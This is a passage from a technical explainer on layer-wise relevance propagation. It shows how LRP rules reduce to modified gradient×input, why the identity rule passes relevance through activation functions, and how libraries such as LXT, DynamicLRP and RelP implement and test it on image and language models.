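| LRP-γ | $(w_{ab}+\gamma w_{ab}^+)\,\dfrac{h_a}{z_a+\gamma z_a^+}$ | (1.21, 1.89) for γ = 1 |
| z+ rule | $w_{ab}^+\,\dfrac{h_a}{z_a^+}$ | (1.67, 1.67) |
| LRP-β | $(1+\beta)\,w_{ab}^+\dfrac{h_a}{z_a^+}-\beta\,w_{ab}^-\dfrac{h_a}{z_a^-}$ | (−6.67, 5.83) for β = 1 |

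Montavon and colleagues use this form in their theoretical argument for the z+ rule. They write the relevance of a unit as $R_j=a_jc_j$, where $a_j$ is its activation and $c_j$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to that unit. They treat $c_j$ as roughly constant because it depends on $a_j$ only through two nested sums. If $c_j$ is constant, the unit's relevance behaves like a rescaled ReLU unit, and a Taylor expansion can divide it among the inputs. In LRP-0 with ReLUs, $c_j$ is exactly constant within each linear piece of the network but jumps at the boundaries between pieces.

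### What happens at zeros

An inactive ReLU unit has $h_a=0$, so $\mathrm{diag}(h)^{-1}$ does not exist. But the unit's row in the next attribution matrix is also zero, because a unit with no activation contributes nothing to the units above. For example, at the inputs (1, 5), the second hidden unit has a pre-activation of −0.5 and its column of $M_1$ is (−4, 5). Since $M_2$ is (1, 0), the product multiplies this column by 0. One can therefore replace 1/0 with 0 in the inverse, or delete the unit.

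Sixt and colleagues note that algorithms based on the z+ rule, unlike backpropagation, do not apply a mask for the ReLU. The hidden layers don't need one because inactive units receive no relevance. When the rule is written with modified derivatives, the mask reappears as the factor $h_a$.

When a pre-activation is exactly zero, the ratio $h_a/z_a$ becomes 0/0. The ReLU also has no derivative there, and common software sets it to 0. If the unit has no bias, using 1 instead would add contributions that sum to zero, so it would change the distribution of relevance but not the total.

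The rules in the table always assign zero relevance to an input of zero. This can be a drawback for images, since a black pixel may be as informative as a white one. Montavon and colleagues list two first-layer rules that avoid this. The $w^2$-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. The $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule replaces each contribution with a term that also depends on the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Neither rule has $x_b$ as a factor, so the final multiplication by the input no longer applies. The cancellation still works in all the layers above, and a program can apply the special rule once at the end.

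The "flat" rule, which Samek and colleagues list as a way to lower the resolution of a heatmap, divides relevance equally among a unit's inputs. In a hidden layer, it would give relevance to inactive units. Their activations are zero, so multiplying them by a finite modified derivative could not produce that relevance.

### Ancona and colleagues' three propositions

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the chain rule and change it. They replace each slope $\sigma'(z)$ along a path with another function $g(z)$, which is unrelated to the layers $g^{(r)}$ above, and define the modified derivative of an output $x_c$ with respect to an input $x_i$ as

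$$\sum_{p:\,i\to c}\;\;\prod_{(b\to a)\,\text{on}\,p} w_{ab}\,g(z_a),$$

where $p$ runs over the paths from $i$ to $c$, and each path contributes one factor $w_{ab}\,g(z_a)$ for every connection $b\to a$ on it. With $g=\sigma'$ this is the ordinary derivative. The definition covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, as long as the network never multiplies two activations together.

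Proposition 1 states that LRP-ε equals the input times this modified derivative, with $g(z)=\sigma(z)/z$. The proof goes by induction from the output to the input, applying the diagonal cancellation at each layer.

1. The relevance of the output unit is its own value, $\sigma(z_c)$. Its input $j$ receives $\sigma(z_c)\cdot w_{cj}x_j/z_c$, which is $x_j$ times $w_{cj}\,g(z_c)$. The claim is therefore true one layer below the output.
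2. Now suppose that in some layer every unit $i$ has relevance $R_i=h_id_i$, where $d_i$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to $h_i$.
3. An input $j$ of that layer receives $\sum_i h_id_i\,w_{ij}x_j/z_i$. Moving $x_j$ out of the sum gives $x_j\sum_i w_{ij}\,(h_i/z_i)\,d_i$.
4. The ratio $h_i/z_i$ is $g(z_i)$, so the sum is the modified chain rule for input $j$. The claim then holds for the layer below, and by repetition for the network's inputs.

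The proof assumes that ε is negligible, so strictly it applies only to LRP-0. The same scheme works for a larger ε if we also include ε in the ratio, as in the table above, and multiply by one more such factor at the output.

**Proposition 2** extends the result to DeepLIFT, a method that explains the difference between a network's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline chosen by the user, such as a black image. DeepLIFT assigns a multiplier to every operation. For a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function, under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, it is the change in output divided by the change in input,

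$$g(z)=\frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(\bar z)}{z-\bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the pre-activation that the baseline produces. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path and adds up the paths, just like the chain rule. The final attribution is the sum times $x-\bar x$, the difference between the input and the baseline. In matrix form the same cancellation takes place, but the diagonal matrices contain differences from the baseline instead of the values themselves.

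By Proposition 3, LRP-ε equals gradient×input if the network uses only ReLUs, because $\sigma(z)/z$ is then the slope of the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues credit this part of the proposition to two papers from 2016. LRP-ε also equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if the network has no biases and its activation functions satisfy $\sigma(0)=0$, because every hidden unit is then zero at the baseline and DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to $\sigma(z)/z$.

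The agreement between LRP-0 and gradient×input also holds in networks with biases. Take a single unit that computes ReLU($x-1$) at $x=3$, where its pre-activation and output are both 2. LRP-0 gives the input a share of 3/2, so its relevance is 3, the same as gradient×input. This exceeds the output because the bias accounts for the remaining −1, so relevance is not conserved between the output and the input. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT does attribute the full output to the input. The pre-activation rises from −1 at the baseline to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the attribution is 2.

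The size of ε matters. With ε = 0.1, $x_1$ receives 0.12 in the small network, while gradient×input gives it 0. For positive $z$, LRP-ε multiplies each unit's modified derivative by $z/(z+\varepsilon)$. This factor is close to 1 for strongly activated units and much smaller for weakly activated ones. LRP-ε with a noticeable ε is therefore gradient×input with the contributions of weakly activated units reduced.

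Ancona and colleagues call derivatives local attributions and attributions that multiply by the input global attributions. In their example, a model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. B has the larger derivative, but if someone invests $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, A accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

### Backward passes that do not fit

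An attribution matrix depends on the network's input but not on the relevance it passes down, so the backward pass is linear in the starting relevance. Doubling the starting relevance doubles the attribution, and the attribution for a sum of two starting vectors is the sum of their attributions.

Guided Backpropagation, an older heatmap method, doesn't have this property. In Sixt and colleagues' formulation, it applies a ReLU to the backward signal at every layer, in addition to the usual mask for inactive units. In the small network, the derivatives at the hidden units are (2, −1). Guided Backpropagation changes them to (2, 0) and returns (2, 2) at the inputs. A user who wants evidence against the class could start from −1 instead of 1. The hidden derivatives are then (−2, 1), which the ReLU changes to (0, 1), and the result is (2, −0.5), whereas a linear pass would have negated the first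 result to give (−2, −2).

For a single backward signal, we can still write the extra ReLU as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. But that matrix changes with the signal, so it isn't a fixed description of the layer. The related methods deconvolution and RectGrad have the same problem. Deconvolution applies the ReLU to the backward signal without the forward-pass mask, and RectGrad sets the lowest values of the signal to zero (the lowest 98% in Sixt and colleagues' setting). The bounds and convergence results for products of matrices don't apply to these methods.

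Ancona and colleagues' definition also excludes networks that multiply activations, but for a different reason. They give the example ReLU($x_1-1$) · ReLU($x_2$). At (3, 2) the output is 4. DeepLIFT's multipliers for the ReLUs are 2/3 and 1, and the ordinary derivative of the product with respect to either factor is 2, so each input receives 4. The backward pass is still linear, but the attributions add up to 8, twice the output. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues thought that LRP rules for such products would need their own implementation outside the modified chain rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* has since proved that changing the derivative of the product is enough to implement the rule that splits relevance equally between the factors.

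### Computing the product without the matrices

For each operation, deep learning software has a backward function that takes a vector from the layer above and returns the product of that vector and the Jacobian, usually called a vector–Jacobian product, without storing the Jacobian itself. For a convolution, this function slides the filters over the vector, much as the forward pass slides them over the input. The 480 billion entries of the first attribution matrix of VGG-16 therefore come from only 1,728 weights and the values in the two layers.

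Montavon and colleagues use such functions to run LRP in four steps per layer. An example is the first layer of the small network under the z+ rule, with inputs (1, 2) and a relevance of (5, 0) at the hidden units.

1. Run the layer forward with only its positive weights. The result is (3, 2).
2. Divide the incoming relevance by this result, which gives (5/3, 0).
3. Pass the quotient through the layer's backward function, again with only the positive weights. This gives (5/3, 5/3).
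4. Multiply by the layer's inputs. The relevances are (5/3, 10/3), or (1.67, 3.33).

Their short sample function copies the layer, sets the copy's negative weights and biases to zero, and then calls the library's forward and backward methods. Using the original weights instead gives LRP-0, and using $w+\gamma w^+$ gives LRP-γ. The numbers from step 3 are the modified derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's inputs. Samek and colleagues say that LRP requires computation on the order of one backward pass, and they report that GPU implementations compute hundreds of explanations per second.

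Some of the work in the four steps is unnecessary. At a hidden layer, step 4 multiplies by the activations, and then step 2 of the next layer down divides by the pre-activations. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, these operations cancel, so the program can pass down the modified derivatives and multiply by the input once at the end.

Ancona and colleagues do this by overriding a gradient. Their example for TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework, registers a new backward function for the activation functions. This function multiplies the incoming gradient by the activation function's output and divides the result by its input, the pre-activation, plus a small constant. Calling the gradient function as usual and multiplying the result by the network's input then gives LRP-ε, except that the code always adds the constant, whereas LRP-ε gives it the sign of the pre-activation. With an activation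 such as tanh, adding the constant to a slightly negative pre-activation can therefore bring the denominator closer to zero.

A stop-gradient achieves the same effect without a new backward function. Writing $\mathrm{sg}$ for the instruction to treat a value as a constant, one replaces the activation function by

$$\sigma(z)\;\longrightarrow\;z\cdot\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\sigma(z)}{z}\right).$$

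Writing the activation $\sigma(z)$ as $z \cdot (\sigma(z)/z)$ leaves the forward pass unchanged, because the two $z$ cancel. In the backward pass, automatic differentiation treats the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ as a constant, so it returns that ratio as the derivative. In PyTorch, the ratio is marked as constant by calling `detach()` on it.

LRP-γ can be implemented by changing the linear layer and leaving the ReLU as it is. Let $\tilde z$ be the pre-activation with the boosted weights $w+\gamma w^+$. Replacing $z$ by $\tilde z\cdot\mathrm{sg}(z/\tilde z)$ leaves the output unchanged but makes the derivative $(w+\gamma w^+)\,z/\tilde z$. For the second hidden unit of the small network and γ = 1, the boosted weights are (4, −0.5), $\tilde z$ is 3 and $z$ is 1. The modified derivatives are therefore (1.33, −0.17), which match the LRP-γ formula. This requires a second forward computation for each linear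 layer. Both replacements need a small constant in the denominator, because a value of exactly zero would otherwise produce 0/0 in the forward pass and corrupt the network's output.

### LXT's Input×Gradient scheme

The same method is now in use for language models. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* documents the approach in LXT, a library that applies LRP to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It works through one block of such a model, which consists of a linear layer, the activation function SiLU and another linear layer:

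$$x_2=W_1x_1,\qquad x_3=\mathrm{SiLU}(x_2),\qquad z=W_2x_3 .$$

LXT applies LRP-ε to the linear layers and passes relevance through the SiLU unchanged. The rule for the upper layer multiplies by $x_3$, and the rule for the lower layer divides by $x_2+\varepsilon$. Combining the steps gives

$$R=x_1\odot W_1^{\top}\left(\frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(x_2)}{x_2+\varepsilon}\odot W_2^{\top}\,\frac{R_z}{z+\varepsilon}\right),$$

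where $R_z$ is the relevance of the block's output. PyTorch already computes the products with $W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top$ in its normal backward pass. Only the fraction with the SiLU differs from ordinary backpropagation, so LXT replaces the derivative of the SiLU and nothing else in this block. To explain one output $z_i$, the user sets its relevance to $z_i$ and all others to zero, which turns the last fraction into a vector with a single 1, apart from ε. The user then calls the standard backward function on $z_i$ and multiplies the gradient at $x_1$ by $x_1$.

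Under the identity rule, relevance passes through the activation function unchanged. In terms of modified derivatives, this means replacing the function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. Replacing the derivative with 1 would give a different result. In a ReLU network, the ratio equals the ordinary derivative, so the scheme returns plain gradient×input.

A whole transformer needs changes to its activation functions, attention layers and normalisation layers. LXT credits the approach to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, which cites earlier implementation tricks as its basis. That paper contributes a PyTorch toolbox called LRPx and a full set of proofs that explicit LRP rules and the modified gradient×input give the same results. Ancona and colleagues had already proved this for linear layers and activation functions.

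### DynamicLRP and the missing operands

With LXT, someone still has to find the layers that need a changed derivative in each new type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a system released in December 2025 and meant to remove this work. It has rules for single operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Researchers keep inventing new layers, but they build them from a limited set of operations, and DynamicLRP has rules for 47 of these operations.

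PyTorch records every forward pass as a graph of operations so that it can compute gradients later. DynamicLRP walks backwards through this graph and applies its own rule at each operation, without changing the model. It visits an operation only after relevance has arrived from everything that used the operation's result.

PyTorch doesn't store the values of $a$ and $b$ when it computes $c=a+b$, because both derivatives are 1 regardless of those values. However, a rule that divides the relevance of $c$ between $a$ and $b$ usually needs them. Sums, means and several operations that join or split arrays have the same problem.

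DynamicLRP handles this with placeholders that Lee and Millan Arias call promises. When the program reaches an addition, it creates a promise that holds the relevance and continues down the graph from each operand, recording how to compute in both directions every operation it passes. When it reaches an operation that has stored enough to recover its own output, it uses that output to recompute the missing operand, divides the relevance, and sends each part down the recorded route. The search always succeeds because every route ends at an input or a parameter, whose values are available.

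Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it back later, can block this procedure. The promise at the addition needs a value from an operation further down. That operation needs relevance from the other branch, which in turn depends on the promise. DynamicLRP resolves this circular dependency by searching ahead of the normal order until it finds the value.

For LRP-0, a program that propagates modified derivatives doesn't need the operands of an addition $c=a+b$. If $a$ receives the share $a/c$ of the relevance $R_c$, then $R_a/a=R_c/c$, so the modified derivative passes through the addition unchanged, just like the ordinary one. LXT relies on this when it leaves additions to PyTorch. DynamicLRP needs the operands because it propagates relevance itself.

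Lee and Millan Arias's rule for addition also divides relevance in proportion to absolute value, so $a$ receives the share $|a|/(|a|+|b|)$. With $a=3$, $b=-1$ and a relevance of 2, LRP-0 assigns 3 and −1, while this rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5. Like the counterexample from Bach and colleagues, the rule conserves relevance but gives a positive score to an operand that lowered the sum.

Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 models for images, text and audio, including Llama, Whisper and the state-space model Mamba. They report rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. The rows of their table add up to only 30,865 operations, but the percentage is the same with either total. Of the 25 operations without rules, 24 are in Mamba and one is in the speech model Wav2Vec2. This coverage only means that the program can finish its backward pass, and is no evidence that the explanations are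 good.

They also prove that running time grows with graph size at the same rate as in a normal backward pass, and that the extra memory is at most proportional to the number of promises times the size of the largest stored array. The searches are short in practice. The image transformer ViT-b-16 needed 224 promises with a combined search length of 227 steps, and a fine-tuned version of the language model Flan-T5-large needed 847 promises and 2,972 steps.

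The next table shows their measurements for two image classifiers. LXT implements AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers, and Zennit is an LRP library for PyTorch. The last column shows how well each method ranks the pixels. Lee and Millan Arias blurred the image in two separate runs, one starting with the most relevant parts and the other with the least relevant. The score is the area between the curves from the two runs, so higher is better.

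| Network | Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-b-16 | Gradient×input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB | −0.003 |
| ViT-b-16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB | 1.46 |
| ViT-b-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB | 1.46 |
| VGG-16 | Gradient (saliency) | 156.83 | 0.89 GB | 0.73 |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 29.41 | 1.4 GB | 1.69 |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB | 1.77 |

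DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP on the transformer but slower than Zennit on VGG-16. It used more memory than the other LRP implementation in both tests because it keeps the full graph. Both LRP implementations were at least six times slower than gradient×input on the transformer. Lee and Millan Arias describe LXT as a library that builds on Zennit and attaches explicit rules to each layer, so the AttnLRP timing probably doesn't reflect the Input×Gradient scheme. A backward pass that only swaps a few derivatives should run nearly as fast as gradient×input.

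## Why does the backward pass skip the activation function?

Under the identity rule, the relevance of an activation $h=\sigma(z)$ passes unchanged to the pre-activation $z$, as if there were no activation function in between.

In gradient form, the rule multiplies by the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$, because a modified derivative $d$ is a relevance divided by the value it belongs to. With $R_z=R_h$, this gives

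$$d_z=\frac{R_z}{z}=\frac{R_h}{z}=\frac{h}{z}\cdot\frac{R_h}{h}=\frac{\sigma(z)}{z}\,d_h .$$

Backpropagation multiplies by the slope $\sigma'(z)$ instead. The two factors are equal for a ReLU, but for other activation functions they can differ in size and even in sign.

### The ratio and the slope

| Activation function | $z$ | Ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ | Derivative $\sigma'(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
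| ReLU | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| GELU | −1 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
| SiLU | −2 | 0.119 | −0.091 |
| tanh | 3 | 0.332 | 0.010 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

The derivative is the slope of the curve at $z$, while the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the same point on the curve. The GELU multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so its ratio is $\Phi(z)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Its derivative is negative for $z$ below about −0.752, because the curve falls until it reaches its minimum there.

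At $z=-1$ the GELU's output is −0.159 and its derivative is negative, so raising $z$ slightly lowers the output. Raising $z$ all the way to 0 increases the output by 0.159. The ratio predicts this increase exactly, while the derivative predicts a fall of 0.083. Attribution usually measures what an input contributed compared with its absence, and for a single GELU the ratio does this better.

The region where the signs differ can contain most of a network's units. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how to read transformers from their weights, measured the pre-activations of its baseline model and found 63.3% of them below −0.752. Each of these units passes back a fairly weak signal, because the ratio there is at most 0.23 and the derivative is never below −0.13.

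### Why the function has to pass through zero

The large values for the sigmoid and the softplus come from their outputs at zero, 0.5 and about 0.69. Splitting the ratio into two parts shows why:

$$\frac{\sigma(z)}{z}=\frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(0)}{z}+\frac{\sigma(0)}{z}.$$

As $z$ approaches 0, the first part approaches the derivative $\sigma'(0)$, and the second part grows without limit unless $\sigma(0)=0$. If $\sigma(0)=0$ and the function is smooth, then by the mean value theorem the ratio equals the curve's slope somewhere between 0 and $z$, so it can never exceed the steepest slope. This applies to tanh, GELU and SiLU, which are smooth and pass through the origin. ReLU also passes through the origin but has a kink there, and its ratio is always 0 or 1.

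If a unit has contributions 1 and −0.99, then $z=0.01$ and the LRP-0 shares are 100 and −99. Suppose the output's modified derivative with respect to the unit is 1. If the unit is a ReLU, its relevance is 0.01 and its inputs receive 1 and −0.99. The small relevance offsets the small denominator, as it did earlier. A sigmoid unit has an activation of 0.5025 at the same point, so its inputs receive about 50.2 and −49.7, even though removing the first contribution would lower the activation by only 0.23. At $z=-0.01$ the ratio of the sigmoid's activation to $z$ is about −50, so a tiny change in the input can also reverse the signs of the relevance its inputs receive.

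The identity rule goes wrong here because the sigmoid outputs 0.5 even when its input is zero, and the rule attributes this constant to inputs that did not produce it. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by subtracting the baseline output first. With a baseline pre-activation of zero, its factor at $z=0.01$ is (0.5025 − 0.5)/0.01 = 0.25.

### Ancona and colleagues' experiments

Ancona and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function on MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a small convolutional network, each in four versions: ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. All versions classified about equally well, with test accuracies of 97.9–98.1% for the fully connected network and 98.6–99.1% for the convolutional one, so a poor explanation of a sigmoid network can't be blamed on poor classification.

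To compare explanations, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ input features, the attributions add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero:

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f\!\left(x_{[S=0]}\right)\qquad\text{for every set } S \text{ of } n \text{ features}.$$

The small ReLU network from before shows how demanding this is. At (1, 2) its output is 5 and the LRP-0 attribution is (0, 5). Setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 5, the sum of the attributions, so Sensitivity-2 holds. Setting only $x_2$ to zero also lowers the output by 5, which matches its attribution. Setting only $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, but its attribution is 0, so Sensitivity-1 fails. No other attribution could satisfy both properties, because its sum would have to equal both 6, the total of the single changes, and 5,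 the joint change. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task.

They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each input and each $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual changes in output. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. They tested LRP-ε, gradient×input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input) and occlusion of one feature at a time.

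LRP-ε matched gradient×input on ReLU networks, as Proposition 3 requires, but failed with the sigmoid and the softplus, where its heatmaps concentrated the attribution on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspect that the cause is the ratio of the activation's output to its input, which only the stabiliser ε keeps bounded. For a sigmoid with input near zero, the bound is about 0.5/ε, so the ratio can still be very large when ε is small. The tanh network did not fail in this way, which fits the explanation, because tanh differs from the ReLU in shape but also outputs zero when its input is zero.

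The other experiments used an image classifier for CIFAR-10, the larger image network Inception V3, and two classifiers of film reviews from the IMDB dataset. They provide less evidence about the identity rule because only the MNIST experiments vary the activation function. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an attribution wrong. On the fully connected IMDB network, which behaves almost linearly, all methods gave the same result. Occlusion was best at finding the few most important features, while LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were better suited to measuring the joint effect of many features.

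The measure depends on what counts as removing a feature. Ancona and colleagues scaled the MNIST images so that the background is −1 and a pen stroke is 1. Setting a pixel to zero therefore makes it grey, and "removing" a background pixel adds some ink. This affects all the methods equally, so it probably doesn't explain why LRP-ε failed on two activation functions and worked on the other two.

### One input, one output

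The simplest argument for the identity rule is that an activation function has one input and one output, so if relevance is conserved, the input must receive all of it. A weighted sum has many inputs, so LRP needs a rule for sharing relevance among them. The identity rule is why the product formula has no matrices for activation functions.

Replacing the small network's ReLUs with GELUs shows how LRP differs from backpropagation. At (1, 2), the pre-activations are still 3 and 1, but the activations are 2.996 and 0.841, and the output is 5.15.

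| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 with the identity rule | 0.31 | 4.84 | 5.15 |
| Gradient×input | −0.14 | 5.13 | 4.99 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 1.08 | 5.42 | 6.50 |

The identity rule conserves the output and gives $x_1$ the right sign, though the score is much smaller than the effect of removing $x_1$. Gradient×input neither conserves the output nor gets the sign right. The example shows that LRP-0 and gradient×input, which are equal with ReLU, can differ with other activation functions, but one example can't show that the identity rule is better in general.

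Not all versions of LRP conserve relevance at the activation function. *LRP4RAG* (2024), which uses LRP to detect hallucinations in language models that answer from retrieved documents, replaces the weights in the LRP-ε formula with the Jacobian of the nonlinear layer. For an activation function, and ignoring ε, this multiplies the relevance by $z\,\sigma'(z)/\sigma(z)$. This factor is 1 for an active ReLU but −0.52 for a GELU at $z=-1$, so the GELU reverses the sign of the relevance and roughly halves its magnitude. In gradient form, the ratio $z/\sigma(z)$ cancels, leaving the factor $\sigma'(z)$, as in ordinary backpropagation.

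The argument from conservation also assumes that all of the output came from the input. Part of the sigmoid's output is a constant, which acts like a bias. Relevance could then be shared between this constant and $z$, so passing all of it to $z$ is no longer the obvious choice.

Binder and colleagues instead justify the identity rule by remarking that it also works in practice for GELU units. They give no measurement to support this, and they only need the rule as a premise for their matrix results.

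### Deep Taylor decomposition

A more ambitious justification derives LRP from calculus. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x)\approx f(\tilde x)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

If $f(\tilde x)=0$, the reference point is a root, and the terms of the sum divide the output among the inputs. A useful root is hard to find for a deep network, and any root found may be so close to $x$ that the differences $x_i-\tilde x_i$ are uninformative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) therefore expands each layer separately, since roots of these simpler functions should be easier to find. The whole chain conserves relevance if every local expansion does.

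For a single ReLU unit with weights $w$, the method starts at the input $x$ and moves along some direction $v$ until the pre-activation reaches zero. The root is $\tilde x=x-\frac{z}{w\cdot v}\,v$, and the relevance $R$ of the unit divides as

$$R_b=\frac{w_bv_b}{\sum_{b'}w_{b'}v_{b'}}\,R .$$

Each direction gives a different rule. The second hidden unit of the small network has weights (2, −0.5) and an activation of 1 for the input (1, 2). The following table uses this activation as the unit's relevance.

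| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root $\tilde x$ | Relevance of $(x_1,x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 2), the input itself | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2, 2) | (0.33, 1.33) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| $w^2$-rule | (2, −0.5), the weights | (0.53, 2.12) | (0.94, 0.06) |

All four roots lie on the line where the pre-activation is zero. Between that line and the input, the unit is active, so the ReLU has a slope of 1 and the expansion is exact. The inputs therefore receive the unit's full relevance whichever root one picks, which for a ReLU is the identity rule.

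The derivation does not work for the GELU. The GELU's only root is at $z=0$, where the slope is 0.5, so a first-order expansion around that root gives 0.5 at $z=1$ instead of the actual 0.841. The identity rule also assigns the missing 0.341 to the inputs, but the expansion does not justify this.

### Sixt and Landgraf's objection

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory fails even for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root and the input lie in the same region. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge these regions, so the method still has the problem it was meant to solve.

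Their main argument concerns how roots depend on the input. To pass relevance from one layer to the next, the theory has to differentiate the relevance of the upper layer. That relevance contains the difference $h-\tilde h(h)$ between a layer's activations and its root, where the root may itself depend on the activations. Differentiating gives

$$1-\frac{\partial\tilde h}{\partial h},$$

written here for a single unit.

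If the root stays fixed when the activations change slightly, the second term is zero. Only the network's ordinary derivatives remain, and the attribution is the gradient times $x-\tilde x$. With a root at the origin, this is gradient×input, the noisy explanation that the layer-wise method was meant to improve on.

If the root moves with the activations, the second term can take almost any value. The theory restricts where a root can lie but not how it moves, so someone can choose the movement to produce whatever attribution they want. In the table above, the root for LRP-0 is always the origin, but the root for the z+ rule is $(x_2/4,\,x_2)$, which moves with $x_2$. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory is not enough to justify a particular explanation if it can justify any explanation.

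In practice, deep Taylor decomposition avoids these derivatives by assuming that each unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the factor can be constant only if the root stays in the input's linear region, which the rules don't ensure. They tested this on a random, untrained ReLU network with three layers of ten units each, comparing the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root for 1,000 inputs. The two gradients must be equal if both points share a region. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, they were equal for only 38.7% of the roots, and the other rules also fell short of 100%. Results from an untrained network are little evidence of how often roots leave the region in real models, but they are enough to refute a general guarantee that roots stay there.

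Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions. But Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with $n$ layers then involves derivatives of order $n$, whose behaviour is unclear. The theory therefore gives even less support for applying the identity rule to GELU networks.

The objection weakens the rules for linear layers more than the identity rule. The choice of root changes how a ReLU unit's inputs share its relevance, as in the table, but not how much relevance passes through the ReLU. The reduction to gradient×input shows that the theory adds nothing in that case, but it doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

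Researchers still use the theory. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how AttnLRP derives its rules for products and the softmax from it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) presents it as the common way to derive LRP rules. The rules can also be defended without the derivation, by judging how well they predict the effects of intervening in a network.

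### Tests on language models

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with activation patching, a direct test of what a component of a network does. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and records how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the same change by multiplying a single gradient by the difference between the two activations. RelP keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified derivative. It uses the identity rule for the GELU and the SiLU, and implements it for the GELU, $z\Phi(z)$, by treating $\Phi(z)$ as a constant.

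The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the test on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. RelP's estimates were consistently closer to the activation patching results than those of attribution patching, which uses the ordinary gradient. The gap was especially large for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and for the residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output. For the feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

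This is strong evidence for the modified backward pass as a whole, and GPT-2 is a GELU network. But RelP also changes the derivatives of the attention and normalisation layers, so we can't attribute the improvement to the identity rule alone. A test of the rule would have to switch only the activation function's factor between $\sigma(z)/z$ and $\sigma'(z)$.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, use the identity rule on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, again together with other LRP rules. They add a value to selected neurons to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, and use the modified gradient to estimate which neurons will help most. On the translation task with Llama 3.2, some of the neurons they sampled from the 16 with the highest estimates lowered the score of the correct word. The effects also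 varied nonlinearly with the size of the intervention and depended on which other neurons were changed. They therefore use the estimate only as a starting point and refine the selection by repeated optimisation.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) arrives at the same factor without using relevance. It writes an activation function as $z$ times a gate and uses the gate in place of the derivative. The gate is $\Phi(z)$ for the GELU and the sigmoid of $z$ for the SiLU, and a temperature $\tau$ controls how gradually it opens. At $\tau=1$ these gates equal $\sigma(z)/z$, so the backward pass through both functions is the same as under the identity rule. For the ReLU, the method uses $\Phi(z/\tau)$, which lets units just below the threshold pass back some signal, whereas under the identity rule they pass back none because their activation is zero.

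## How are batch normalisation, biases and skip connections handled?

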